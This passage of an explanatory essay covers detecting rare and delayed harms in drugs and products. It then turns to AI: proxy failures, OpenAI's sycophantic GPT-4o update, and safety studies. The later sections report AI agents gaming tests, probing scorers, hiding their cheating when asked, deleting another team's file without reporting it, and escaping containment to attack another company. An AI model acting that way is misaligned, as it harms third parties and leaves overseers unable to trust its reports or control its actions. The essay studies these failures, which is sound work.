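Drug regulators ask for far fewer. The European Medicines Agency's *ICH Topic E 1 Population Exposure* (1995) is an international guideline for drugs taken for months or years to treat non-life-threatening conditions. It recommends that about 1,500 people take the drug before approval, including 300 to 600 for six months and 100 for a year. If none of those 100 has a serious reaction, the risk over a year could still be 3%. The guideline states that companies are not expected to characterise harms that affect fewer than 1 patient in 1,000.

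In *Number of Patients Studied Prior to Approval of New Medicines*, Duijnhoven, Straus and colleagues looked at 200 medicines that the European Union approved between 2000 and 2010. Before approval, companies had studied a median of 1,708 people for ordinary medicines and 438 for medicines for rare diseases. If a drug harms 1 person in 10,000, there is an 84% chance that it will harm none of 1,708 people studied. If two million people then take the drug, it will harm about 200.

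The rule of three works only for a harm that people would recognise as unusual. Many survivors of heart attacks die whatever they take, so no trial of heart drugs will be free of deaths, and researchers have to compare two groups. The *power* of such a trial is its chance of detecting a difference of a given size if the difference is real. Hickey, Grant and colleagues (2018), in *Statistical primer*, give a formula for the number of patients each group needs. For 80% power at the usual 5% significance level it is

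n = [1.96 × √(2p(1 − p)) + 0.84 × √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₂ − p₁)²,

where p₁ and p₂ are the two death rates and p is their average. In CAST the rates were 3.5% on placebo and 8.3% on the drugs. Putting those in gives about 377 patients per group, half as many as CAST had. The manufacturers could have run a trial of that size before the drugs went on sale, though they would have needed to expect a large effect to think it big enough. If the drugs had raised the death rate by half as much, each group would have needed about 1,220 patients.

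A trial needs many more patients to detect a rarer harm. Duijnhoven and colleagues give the example of rosiglitazone, a diabetes drug that the EU suspended after a pooled analysis linked it to heart attacks. About 36 in 10,000 patients in the comparison groups had a heart attack, and the drug seemed to raise the odds by 43%. A trial would have needed about 30,000 patients in each group to detect that increase. No company would run such a trial before approval, and patients who needed the drug would have waited years for the result.

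### When the harm comes after the study ends

A bigger trial doesn't help if it finishes too soon. Let F be the share of the eventual harm that has appeared by the end of the study. The chance of a clean result is then

(1 − r × F)ⁿ.

If F is zero, this equals 1 for any n. Even a trial of ten million people would find nothing if the product killed all of them later.

If F is small but not zero, the rule of three puts an upper limit on r × F rather than on r. Suppose researchers follow 1,500 people for five years and see no cases, and that only 1% of the eventual cases appear that early. They can be confident that the risk in the first five years is below 0.2%, but the lifetime risk could be as high as 20%. Among Selikoff's insulation workers, the excess of lung cancer became statistically clear only after 25 years of follow-up, according to Gee and Greenberg.

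The drug guideline relies on experience to deal with this. Most side effects first appear within a few months, so it treats six months as normally enough to see the pattern. It calls for a longer or larger study if animal experiments, related drugs or the way the drug behaves in the body suggest that harm could come late. It adds that a larger study may be needed if the benefit is uncertain because it rests on a surrogate endpoint. Using knowledge of mechanisms to decide when to study a drug further is sensible, because it can warn people years before any patient falls ill. These precautions would still miss late effects that resemble nothing seen before.

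### What is it worth to find out?

Testing takes money and time, so people need a way to decide how much to do. The *value of information* is how much better the average result of people's best decision would be with the information than without it.

Suppose a product brings benefits worth 10 units and has a 1% chance of a hidden harm worth 500. Releasing it is worth, on average,

10 − 0.01 × 500 = 5,

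which is better than the zero from keeping it back. Someone who knew the truth beforehand would release the product only if it was safe, for an average of

0.99 × 10 = 9.9.

Perfect knowledge is therefore worth 4.9 units, almost as much as the product itself.

Real tests miss some hazards and raise some false alarms. If a test detects the hazard with probability p and wrongly condemns a safe product with probability f, then acting on its result adds

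4.9 × p − 9.9 × f.

A good test, with p at 0.9 and f at 0.1, is worth about 3.4. If p was 0.05 for the 1925 study of leaded petrol, that study was worth less than 0.25 even if it had no chance of a false alarm. If p is 0.4 and f is 0.2, people would do slightly better to ignore the test.

Waiting for the answer also has a price. Suppose the 10 units of benefit arrive at one a year for ten years, and that the harm depends only on how many people have used the product. A cautious seller could supply a tenth of the customers for the first year and everyone else after that:

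| Plan | Average result |
|---|---|
| Release to everyone at once | 5.0 |
| Wait a year for a perfect test | 8.9 |
| Release in stages, if any harm shows within the first year | 8.5 |
| Release in stages, if the harm shows only later | 4.1 |

Staged release does nearly as well as the perfect test if the harm shows up in time. If it doesn't, the seller loses most of a year's benefit and protects nobody. Waiting for a perfect test is worthwhile here only if the result comes within about five years, and a 25-year wait would be longer than the product's life.

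These sums need a best estimate of the danger, but the rule of three gives only an upper limit, as Winkler, Smith and Fryback point out in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*. If 1,500 people take a drug and none is harmed, the limit is 1 in 500. A planner who multiplied that by a million users would expect 2,000 victims, even though the trial found none. They argue that it is better to be "candid than conservative" and to combine the trial with other knowledge, such as how similar drugs have behaved. However, the people who know most about a product are often the ones selling it.

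### Which precautions would have helped?

When someone already knew about a danger, a duty to disclose it would have helped most and cost least. Boeing could have sent its simulator results to the FAA, and Arconic its fire test results to the certifiers, at almost no cost. The duty has to bind governments too, because the 2001 cladding test was a government test. Someone also needs to be responsible for combining the disclosed information, which nobody at the FAA did for MCAS.

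The first tests of a product should copy the conditions in which people will use it. Regulators have often assumed that people would handle products more carefully than they did. The European Environment Agency gives the example of MTBE, a petrol additive that seemed a simple solution to the problem of lead in exhaust. American regulators underestimated how much MTBE would leak from storage tanks at filling stations, and it gave groundwater a lasting taste and smell. Specialists in engines and air pollution had dominated the assessment and largely disregarded the existing information about water. PCBs, a group of long-lived industrial chemicals, were supposed to stay inside sealed equipment, but badly maintained equipment leaked, and some people disposed of the chemicals illegally.

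Independence matters in a test as well as realism, and the road tests that exposed Volkswagen had both. The European Environment Agency complains that regulators depend on information that manufacturers produce and own. It also helps to vary the details of a test, as Europe's road test for cars now does.

It's often quicker to check a benefit than to find a harm. Trial data from 1953 showed that DES did not prevent miscarriages in certain groups of mothers. Doctors could have stopped giving it to them then, without knowing anything about cancer, but companies went on marketing it and regulators did not ban it for another 20 to 30 years. Checking the benefit would also have been enough to reject the flame retardants in California's sofa foam.

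Asking what the objective omits takes even less effort. Manheim recommends that people who design a metric first imagine how someone could game it, and think through why raising it should serve the goal. He relates this to the "pre-mortem", in which a team supposes that its plan has already failed and tries to explain why. At General Motors in 1921, someone could have asked where the lead would go after it left the engine. At Boeing, an engineer asked what would happen if the single sensor failed, but colleagues did not investigate properly. So the question is useful only if someone has to answer it. It can also raise more concerns than anyone could test, and nobody in 1930 could have included damage to the ozone layer among them.

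Monitoring after release can reveal harms that no trial is large or long enough to detect, but only if people look for the right ones. Duijnhoven and colleagues note that reports from doctors and patients can reveal a rare reaction to a drug, but not a rise in a common illness that takes years to develop. A doctor has no reason to report one more heart attack. American and European projects therefore automatically search large collections of health records for illnesses that are unusually common among people who take a particular drug.

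British officials failed to look for evidence of the risks when BSE, or mad cow disease, appeared in 1986. The government's early position relied on the belief that cows did not pass the disease to their calves, but research to check this began only in 1989 and eventually showed that they did. Nobody ever surveyed how many infected but healthy-looking cattle were entering the food supply. According to the European Environment Agency, the government kept citing an absence of evidence when nobody was looking for it.

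When the science of the time can't predict a danger, the main protection is being able to undo what was done. People can sometimes judge whether that will be possible without knowing what the harm will be. The European Environment Agency lists three warning signs that were visible early on with CFCs and PCBs: the substances were new to nature, they lasted a long time, and they spread everywhere. If a problem ever developed, both it and the substance would take many years to go away. By this reasoning, a refrigerant that breaks down within weeks is safer than one that lasts a century, even if chemists know of nothing wrong with either. This is a weak argument for banning the long-lived refrigerant, but a good reason to prefer the short-lived one when both work equally well.

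### Collingridge's dilemma

The British scholar David Collingridge argued in 1980 that people usually don't know about a technology's harmful effects while it is still easy to change. By the time they do, in his words, "change has become expensive, difficult and time consuming" (quoted in Edge's *What Is Your Favorite Deep, Elegant, or Beautiful Explanation?*, 2012).

*Social Control of Technological Risks* explains that governments need legal authority, administrative capacity and enough political support to change a technology, as well as the engineering ability. The conditions that give people knowledge also often make control harder. For example, a product in wide use yields plenty of evidence, but it also has workers, owners and customers who want to keep it.

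Leaded petrol fits the dilemma well. In 1925 few cars burned it and Ethyl had stopped selling it, so a ban would have been easy, but the evidence of harm to the public was slight. Fifty years later the evidence was strong, but refineries and engines everywhere depended on lead. Collingridge advised choosing technologies that are easy to correct and keeping alternatives available in case they are needed. In 1925 that would have meant keeping ethanol blends on the market.

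But the dilemma is a poor excuse in many of the other cases. Boeing and the British government had their evidence years before any airline flew the MAX or anyone clad Grenfell Tower. The knowledge existed while people could still act on it, but those who needed it did not have it. The European Environment Agency also found that in many of its fourteen histories, adequate information existed well before regulators acted decisively, but decision-makers received it late or discounted it.

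### False alarms and the price of caution

The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* recommends the *precautionary principle*, under which governments may act against a serious possible harm before scientists have established whether it is real. The agency thinks decision-makers should say openly how much proof they require, which could range from a scientifically based suspicion to proof beyond reasonable doubt. It believes they tend to ask for too much, partly because the costs of prevention are usually tangible and often short term, while the costs of failing to act are more diffuse and arrive later.

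In the worked example, even weak evidence of harm is enough to justify holding the product back. Releasing it stops being worthwhile once the chance of harm passes 10/500, or 2%. At 3%, people should hold it back if they cannot test it, even though it will turn out to be safe 97 times in 100. A government that follows this rule will raise many false alarms and still be right to follow it. If the possible harm were 15 instead of 500, the threshold would be about 67%, and the government would need strong evidence before it acted.

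Critics such as Aaron Wildavsky, Cass Sunstein and John Graham object that regulators will end up banning or restricting things that are harmless, and that people will lose the benefits, including benefits to health. The best evidence against them is a study of their own examples. Hansen and Tickner, in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, a chapter of the European Environment Agency's second report on late lessons, collected 88 cases that various writers had called false alarms. They counted a case as genuine only if a government had taken regulatory action and scientists had later become highly confident that the suspected risk did not exist. Their classification comes out as follows:

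| Verdict | Cases |
|---|---|
| The risk was real | 28 |
| The science is still unsettled | 32 |
| No government regulated it | 11 |
| The critics had looked at only part of the risk | 7 |
| Acting on one risk would create or increase another | 6 |
| Genuine false alarm | 4 |

The 28 real risks include the destruction of the ozone layer and asbestos in schools, so some critics had chosen poor examples of false alarms. The four genuine false alarms were all American. In 1971 the Department of Agriculture encouraged farmers to plant extra maize against a blight that did far less damage than it had feared. In 1977 the government required a cancer warning on the sweetener saccharin, which causes bladder tumours in rats by a mechanism that appears not to matter in people. Regulators also delayed food irradiation, which kills bacteria, from the late 1960s until the early 1980s.

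In January 1976, twelve soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey fell ill with a new strain of swine flu that resembled the 1918 virus, and one died. President Ford decided to vaccinate the whole country. The epidemic never came, but the vaccine seemed to cause Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare nerve disease, in one in every 100,000 to 200,000 people. By mid-December officials had reports of 107 cases, including six deaths, and stopped the programme after 40 million people had been vaccinated. By the rule of three, a trial would have needed at least 300,000 people to rule out a reaction that rare, but officials detected it within months through monitoring.

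One of the government's advisers had suggested making the vaccine and storing it until the virus reappeared. Others had reason to think that distributing it would then take too long. In the 1957 pandemic, most of the vaccine arrived too late, and about 70,000 Americans died. A general rule to be cautious could not have settled the matter, because guarding against the flu meant rushing the vaccine.

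Hansen and Tickner conclude that false alarms are few compared with missed dangers and that fear of them is misplaced, but their evidence does not establish this. Cox (2007) objected in *Regulatory False Positives* that the criteria in an earlier version of the study labeled highly uncertain risks as real. In one case, he says, the researchers treated an assumption that children swallow contaminated soil as evidence that the risk from dioxin was real. The study's definition also makes false alarms harder to confirm than real risks, because scientists can rarely be highly confident that something is harmless. This leaves 32 cases unresolved, some of which may be false alarms.

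The count also leaves out alarms that did harm without leading to regulation. Fears that the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine caused autism led some British parents to refuse it, but the count excludes this case because health agencies never restricted the vaccine. A list of alleged false alarms, like a list of famous disasters, also doesn't show how often things go wrong. To measure that, someone would have to take every precautionary rule a government adopted in a given period, including those nobody complained about, and find out decades later which had been needed.

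Governments also have options other than banning something or doing nothing. In the 1970s scientists found that nitrites, which keep bacon and ham free of the bacteria that cause botulism, can form carcinogens in the body. A ban would have reduced the risk of cancer but raised the risk of botulism. In 1978 American officials instead ordered producers to use less nitrite and to add vitamin C or a similar compound, which blocks the reaction that forms the carcinogens, and then tested the bacon. Within a year, nearly all of it had no measurable amount of them. Hansen and Tickner report that the nitrite left in cured meat has since fallen to a fifth of its earlier level, and that the protection against botulism has not weakened.

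## What do these cases show about AI systems, and where does the comparison fail?

Engineers usually make a product safe by trial and error. The 737 MAX now compares both of its sensors, and Europe tests its cars on the road, because people found the problems and fixed them. Some researchers doubt that trial and error will work for advanced AI. John Wentworth, who studies *alignment* (how to make AI systems do what people intend), made this argument in *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* (2022), with leaded petrol as a historical parallel.

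### Wentworth's argument

Wentworth starts from the premise that trial and error works in most technical fields. People try a design, see what goes wrong and fix it. If this also works for AI, he reasons, humanity will probably survive. So if AI does kill everyone, trial and error has probably failed. He concludes that anyone who wants to reduce the risk should concentrate on how trial and error might fail.

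This tells researchers where to look, but not how likely a disaster is. Suppose trial and error works in 90% of possible futures, each with a 1% chance of catastrophe, and fails in the other 10%, each with a 50% chance. The total risk is

0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 5.9%.

Failures of trial and error account for 5 of those 5.9 points, even though they are rare in this example.

The argument therefore depends on how often problems with AI will stay hidden. Researchers already worried that an AI system's abilities might jump so suddenly that its first design would have to be right, or that a system might behave well only to deceive the people watching it. Wentworth thinks more ordinary causes of hidden problems are at least as important.

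People may hide problems without meaning to. Wentworth imagines a software executive who pays developers to reduce the number of error messages on a dashboard. The developers stop the program from reporting errors, so it fails silently. He thinks *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, a common way of training AI, does something similar. People rate a system's answers, and training makes highly rated answers more likely. This removes faults that the raters notice but also favours those they miss.

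People may not think to ask the right question. In another of his examples, someone asks a future AI to design a cheap fusion generator that people can build in a garage. The generator works, and the plans spread online. Anyone can easily turn it into a bomb. The AI would have explained this if asked, but nobody asked. Testing would not have prompted the question, because the generator never explodes in normal use.

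An AI could suggest what to ask, but people might not be able to judge its advice. Wentworth compares such people to a medieval lord whose enemy is making gunpowder. One adviser warns that the powder will explode, and another says that making it is a ritual that lets the enemy see from afar. The lord knows too little chemistry to tell who is right.

The harm may also take too long to appear, as it did with leaded petrol. Wentworth argues that no laboratory test could have revealed the damage, because the test would have had to run for decades on a large scale, "and that's exactly what happened".

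Wentworth's last point, which he takes from the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, is that trial and error can show which arguments persuade Bob to vote for Alice, but not whether voting for her would help create the society Bob wants, because nobody can measure that in the same way. In most fields, he says, people know what they want from a design, whereas in alignment working that out is a central part of the problem.

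### Was leaded petrol that kind of failure?

Wentworth is right that running an engine in a laboratory could not have revealed a small loss of intelligence in children. But he calls the problems with leaded petrol "nonobvious", even though Alice Hamilton and other critics had identified the hazard by the 1925 conference. The failure was partly institutional, since no one independent was responsible for checking their concern by measuring the lead in people's bodies as sales grew.

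CFCs are a better example of a question nobody could have thought to ask, and asbestos of harm that appears late.

Whether a hazard was undetectable or neglected matters more for choosing a remedy than for deciding how much to worry. Better institutions would not have helped against an undetectable hazard, but they probably would have helped with lead. That is reassuring about AI only if the institutions that oversee it are better than those of 1925. Wentworth himself accepts that large organisations hide problems all the time. He thinks humanity has survived this only because it is hard to wipe out a species with twentieth-century technology.

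### Could trial and error still succeed?

Critics object that trial and error rarely succeeds or fails completely. They argue that training on human ratings fixes some problems and hides others, and that it could still determine whether alignment succeeds if AI turns out to be only moderately hard to align. Wentworth answers that companies will fix visible problems anyway because customers complain about them, so extra research on such methods would rarely matter.

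The historical cases count against that answer, though they are not very reassuring. Volkswagen knew its cars polluted too much, and Boeing knew a test pilot had reacted too slowly. Neither company fixed the problem until outsiders or a crash forced it to, and few customers could have complained, because they could not see the danger.

In a longer reply, *Worlds Where Iterative Design Succeeds?* (2025), Max Harms imagines an AI equal to about a thousand very clever people working at high speed. Its makers have trained it, imperfectly, to be *corrigible*, meaning that it accepts correction and lets people shut it down. An extremely cautious team reads its reasoning, inspects its internal workings, sets traps for it and tries to improve it step by step. Harms agrees with Wentworth that building such a system would be reckless and would probably end badly, and disputes only that failure is certain.

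Harms guesses that a sudden jump in ability has a 25% chance of ruining the project, deception or hidden problems 50%, and confusion about what corrigibility really is 70%. If these risks are independent, the chance of success is

0.75 × 0.5 × 0.3 ≈ 11%.

He presents this as thinking aloud. The result depends heavily on treating the dangers as independent, but a team good enough to avoid one may be more likely to avoid the others. In the best case, the same guesses would give a 30% chance of success. Any danger missing from the list would lower that chance.

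Harms and Wentworth disagree most about what an AI's good behaviour proves. Harms compares the AI to a pupil learning algebra. A pupil who passes harder and harder tests without hints may still not understand algebra, but each pass is some evidence that they do. Wentworth replies that training can select for answers that sound as if the system had searched its own reasoning for problems, but not for the search itself. He also thinks people who measure a convenient stand-in usually misunderstand how it relates to what they care about, and would do better to ignore the stand-in.

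The medical cases offer some support for both. Doctors misread extra heartbeats in the way Wentworth describes, but viral load proved a good guide to the health of people with HIV. Researchers could tell the good surrogate from the bad one because they could eventually count deaths. For an AI system, they would need to know how it behaves when nobody is checking, which is much harder to observe.

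### A health algorithm that predicted cost

Proxy failures have already occurred in AI systems in use. Many American hospitals offer extra appointments and specialist nurses to patients with complex needs, and use algorithms to help choose those patients. Companies apply such algorithms to about 200 million people a year, by industry estimates. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues examined one of these algorithms in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019).

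The hospitals wanted to find the patients who needed the most care. The algorithm predicted how much each patient would cost in the coming year, a sensible proxy because sicker people usually cost more. But about $1,800 less a year was spent on Black patients than on equally ill White patients, according to an article in the AI Incident Database. The researchers attribute this to unequal access to care. The algorithm therefore ranked Black patients as less needy than they were.

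Obermeyer and colleagues used records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital from 2013 to 2015. Patients who scored above the 97th percentile qualified for the programme automatically. At that score, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and White patients 3.8. The researchers then simulated a fairer ranking by replacing healthier White patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until those at the margin were equally ill. In the simulation, the proportion of automatically qualifying patients who were Black rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

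Their test for bias was whether

E[health | score, Black] = E[health | score, White],

where E means the average. Once we know a patient's score, learning the patient's race should not change our estimate of how ill they are. This resembles Prentice's condition for a surrogate endpoint, with race in place of treatment.

Simpler checks would have missed the problem. Black patients were considerably sicker than White patients, so on average their scores were slightly higher and their care cost more ($8,442 a year compared with $7,540). *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* points out that cost would have passed a conventional validity check as a reliable measure.

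The algorithm's maker, Optum, repeated the analysis on nearly 3.7 million patients nationwide. Black patients had 48,772 more chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Common healthcare algorithm biased*. Optum then worked with the researchers on a version that predicted illness as well as cost. That version reduced the bias by 86%, according to Chicago Booth's *How Some Experiments Use Emails to Control for Systemic Bias*, or by 84%, according to PBS's *Racially-biased medical algorithm prioritizes white patients over black patients*.

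Optum nevertheless called the study's conclusions "misleading", as Morse reports in *Study finds racial bias in Optum algorithm*, because hospitals also consider other information when they choose patients. This is a fair point about patients with middling scores, whose own doctors were asked to decide, but not about patients the hospital selected automatically. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* notes that the study covered only one algorithm at one medical centre, though Optum's national data largely resolve this concern for its own product. The evidence of bias is therefore strong, but the evidence of injury is weaker because the researchers did not count patients who became sicker for lack of extra help.

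### The update that flattered users

In April 2025 OpenAI released a new version of GPT-4o, then a main model behind ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered people, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged them to act on impulse.

To train a model, OpenAI has it write answers, scores them using several reward signals, and adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. The signals cover qualities such as correctness, safety and helpfulness. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. This was reasonable because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but users sometimes prefer an agreeable answer to a good one. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main signal, which had been limiting flattery.

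A modest change in weight can have this effect. Suppose the main signal gives a candid answer 8 points and a flattering one 6, while user ratings give them 5 and 9. If ratings have weight w and the main signal has weight 1 − w, the totals are

candid: 8 − 3w

flattering: 6 + 3w.

Training favours the candid answer until w reaches one third, and the flattering one after that.

The new version did well on OpenAI's standard tests, and a small group of users who tried it liked it, but some expert testers said it "felt" slightly off. None of OpenAI's pre-release checks tested for flattery, although staff had discussed the risk. OpenAI released the version because users had responded well, and later described this as the wrong decision. The user trial was a weak check for flattery because it measured the same approval that training had just increased.

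OpenAI completed the release on Friday 25 April. By Sunday it could see that something was wrong, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions. On Monday it began restoring the old version, which took about 24 hours. It has since promised to test for flattery and to block releases over faults in behaviour, even when users like the product.

The episode supports Wentworth's view of human ratings, because the ratings rewarded flattery and then helped it get through review. It also supports his critics, because OpenAI found and reversed the mistake in less than a week. But the flattery was blatant, and a subtler form could have lasted much longer. This is a mild case of proxy failure, because OpenAI described a risk to users' mental health but did not report how many people, if any, were harmed.

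### Agents that cheat

An AI *agent* carries out a task on a computer on its own, for example by writing and running programs. Agents sometimes cheat, passing a test in a way that defeats its purpose. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests launched in December 2026, gives the share of runs in which each of 20 models cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. The rates ranged from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026).

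In one scenario, an agent was asked to free up space in a file store shared by several teams. It deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion. This freed up space as requested, but it harmed the other team in a way the objective did not account for.

The estimates are imprecise. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 4.1%, with a plausible range of 1.2% to 7.8%, so small differences between the best models mean little. The gap between the best and worst models is too large to be due to chance. Gray Swan pays for its public tests itself, but it also sells private tests to AI developers.

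Britain's AI Security Institute looked for cheating in its tests of hacking skill, in which a model must break into a simulated system and find a hidden string of characters while following set rules. A second AI model read the record of each run and marked actions that broke the rules, and staff compared its results with cases they had identified by hand. The institute's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model tested tried to cheat at least sometimes. The measured rates are minimums, because the second model could miss cases.

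When AISI asked the models afterwards what they had done, they did not consistently admit to cheating, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. They often did not mention it in their written reasoning either. This supports part of Wentworth's reply to Harms, since a model's account of its conduct is evidently a poor proxy for what it did. AISI does not claim that the models meant to deceive anyone, and some may have misunderstood the rules.

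Telling AI models not to cheat reduces cheating but doesn't eliminate it. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, gave 22 models 23 hacking tasks under three sets of instructions and audited all 1,518 runs. With no warning, models passed 41.5% of the tasks but solved only 26.1% without cheating. The strictest instructions, which listed forbidden actions and threatened automatic failure, reduced the rate of cheating from 33.0% to 8.5%, but eight models still passed some tasks by cheating. Four models cheated more after a warning, but some of that increase could be chance because each model had only 23 runs under each set of instructions.

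Models also changed how they cheated, searching the internet for answers less and probing the testing system more, much as furniture makers in California replaced one flame retardant with another. NIST, the American standards agency, had earlier detected cheating in only 0.3% of records from a set of hacking tasks, according to Kouremetis. NIST cautioned that it was reviewing data collected for other purposes and could have missed cases.

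Such cheating can hurt people outside the test. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test escaped the closed system meant to contain them and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Faisal reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages while looking for ways to fool the automatic scorer.

### A wrong objective, or a right one wrongly learned?

The cost algorithm did what its designers specified, but they had specified the wrong objective. An AI system can also go wrong when its objective is specified correctly. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes systems that learn to pursue a different goal that happened to earn the same reward in training.

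In one of their examples, an agent in a simulated world earns points for visiting coloured spheres in the right order. During training it has a partner that visits them in that order, and it learns to follow the partner. The researchers then swap in a partner that uses the wrong order. The agent still follows, moving skilfully around obstacles but losing points, even though it can see its score. The reward was correct throughout, but in training, following the partner and visiting the spheres in order had led to the same behaviour.

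In a second example, an agent gains points for collecting apples and loses them when monsters catch it. It can also pick up shields. The researchers trained it on episodes of 25 steps, during which monsters were almost always around, then ran it for 200 steps. After it destroyed the monsters, it kept collecting shields it no longer needed and gathered fewer apples. An agent trained on episodes of 100 steps did not have this problem. As with asbestos, the observation period was too short for the conditions that mattered to arise.

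One way to tell the two failures apart is to check how the system scores on its stated objective in actual use. If it scores well and people still suffer, the objective is wrong. The cost algorithm could predict cost accurately and still pass over sick people. If the system is competent but scores badly, as the sphere agent did, it has probably learned the wrong goal. To fix these failures, Optum needed to predict something other than cost, while the shield-collecting agent needed more varied training with the same reward.

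Either failure can cause agents to cheat, and a cheating rate alone is not enough to tell which one did. If a scorer in training gave full marks for a faked result, the objective was wrong. The two failures can also combine. According to Faisal, Anthropic reported in August 2026 that models that had learned to cheat in training later misbehaved more seriously in other ways.

Nearly all the historical cases involve a wrong objective, so they are a poor guide to cases where an AI system is given the right objective but learns the wrong one. A Colombian officer knew that his superiors had asked for dead guerrillas, not dead farmers. The closest human parallel to learning the wrong objective is surrogation, in which managers come to treat a measure as if it were the strategy it is meant to track.

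Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, argue that both failures are inevitable. They divide the gap between a trained system and a perfect solution to its stated objective into three errors:

gap = approximation error + estimation error + optimisation error.

An AI system has three sources of error: the model is too limited to represent the perfect solution, its training data differ from the real world, and training stops before finding the best version. None of these errors can be negative, and in practice none is zero, so the system never quite satisfies its objective. The objective also never quite captures what people want. The researchers conclude that developers of general-purpose AI need a limit on optimisation, because nobody can tell in advance when more of it will start to do harm.

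The first part is sound but proves little by itself, because every bridge also differs slightly from its design. A gap harms people only if it is large or grows under pressure. Maier and colleagues think strong optimisation will plausibly make it grow by default. Mathematical results on Goodhart's law show that the gap grows with some kinds of error but not others, and nobody has established which kind advanced AI systems have.

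### Search, spread and withdrawal

AI systems can search harder for ways to raise a score than the earlier products could. In the model of an incomplete proxy, the worst harm comes when someone pushes the proxy to its limit. Hospital managers seldom had the time or ingenuity to do that, but an agent can try far more approaches than a person. Even so, AISI found no clear tendency for more capable models to try to cheat more often, and concluded that the training method matters a great deal. It warns that a more capable model could do more damage even if it cheated at the same rate, because its cheating may be harder to detect.

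Faults also spread faster in AI systems. Leaded petrol took years to reach most drivers, while OpenAI finished releasing its update in two days, when 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. Most clerks at Wells Fargo did not open fake accounts, because people under the same pressure differ in conscience. But copies of an AI model are identical, so they all share the same weaknesses.

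On the other hand, testers can run the same model thousands of times and change one thing at a time. Kouremetis could give every model the same task with and without a warning, which nobody could have done with army officers. Few drug trials can include the 30,000 people needed to rule out a one-in-10,000 harm, but testers can often run software that many times.

However, repeating a test does not make it realistic. A model that can distinguish a test from real use may behave well only in the test, as Volkswagen's cars did. Repetition also does not reveal harm that builds up slowly. Testers would learn little from a million short conversations about how a year of flattery affects one person. In a statement quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

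A company that runs a model on its own computers can withdraw it almost at once, whereas asbestos remains in buildings. Withdrawing the model does not restore a deleted file or undo an attack on another company. A developer also cannot withdraw a model after publishing it for anyone to download, and four of the models in Gray Swan's cheating test have been published this way.

Quick withdrawal also depends on someone noticing the fault. ChatGPT's users could see the flattery, and it lasted less than a week. Patients whom the cost algorithm had ranked too low had no way of knowing. The study that revealed the bias came out in 2019, using hospital records from 2013 to 2015. Its researchers had obtained both the algorithm's scores and the patients' medical records, which outsiders rarely see together.
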